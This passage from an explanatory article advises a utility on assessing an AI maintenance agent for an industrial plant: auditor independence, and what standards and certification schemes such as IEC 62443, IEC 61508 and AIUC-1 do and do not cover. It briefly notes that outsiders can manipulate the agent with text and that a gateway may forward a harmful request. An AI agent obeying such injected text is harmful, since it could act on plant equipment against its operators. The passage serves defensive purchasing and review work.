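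Both sides of the dispute over qualifications are partly right, since METR's staff know how models misbehave, while established security firms know how to investigate a break-in and have more people. Neither kind of knowledge is a substitute for financial independence. Barring everyone with ties to the industry would improve independence but leave even fewer people able to do the work, so requiring full disclosure of ties and banning only the closest ones seems more practical for now.

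These auditors examine AI developers rather than power companies. A firm that tests industrial networks can check the one-way link, the gate and the stop drills, which support most of the utility's case. The utility would also need a specialist in attacks on language models. It should pay both reviewers itself, give them the results of failed tests as well as successful ones, and let them report directly to its board.

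### What certificates cover

A buyer may hope a certificate will replace some of this work. The table lists the main standards and schemes a supplier might mention.

| Standard or scheme | What it covers | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Basic security practices for AI models and systems, from design to retirement | How often attacks succeed, or whether the system suits an industrial plant |
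| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems, with certificates for suppliers' development processes, components and whole systems | Whether an AI model's decisions are right |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety, with certificates for equipment up to a given SIL | That an AI model attached to the equipment is safe |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Methods and risks when AI has a role in functional safety | Compliance, because it is a technical report without requirements |
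| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI, with certificates for the organisation | That any particular agent is safe |
| AIUC-1 | A company's controls for an AI agent, with an audit and technical tests | The security of the buyer's own network and settings |

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes standards but does not certify products, so a supplier that claims to follow its AI standard, TS 104 223, should say who checked the claim. CISA and ASD's ACSC list TS 104 223 among the leading AI standards, but warn that current international AI standards mostly fit IT rather than operational technology.

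IEC 62443 fits the utility's plant better. It defines security levels from 1 to 4 based on how capable an attacker the system should withstand, and it has operators divide a network into zones and control the links between them. An assessor could use it to check the boundary between the maintenance agent and the controllers. The standard was not written for software that an outsider can manipulate with text, so a certified gateway would still forward a harmful request that its rules allow.

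Standards for AI in functional safety are less mature. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, gives engineers a common way to discuss AI in safety functions, and a planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Until such requirements are in use, a supplier that advertises a "SIL 2 AI agent" should explain which component has the certificate. It may be a conventional controller that keeps the AI within limits, which would be a sensible design, but the certificate would not cover the AI.

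Certification of agents themselves is new. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, launched the AIUC-1 scheme in 2025. An insurer's backing helps because an insurer that certifies weak agents may have to pay for their mistakes. But the insurer also earns money by approving customers, and it has few past losses on which to base its prices.

The utility should ask which version of the agent the certifier tested, with which tools, and on what date. If the supplier has since replaced the model, or if the utility plans to add a web search tool that the certifier didn't test, the certificate covers a different agent from the one the utility would connect.
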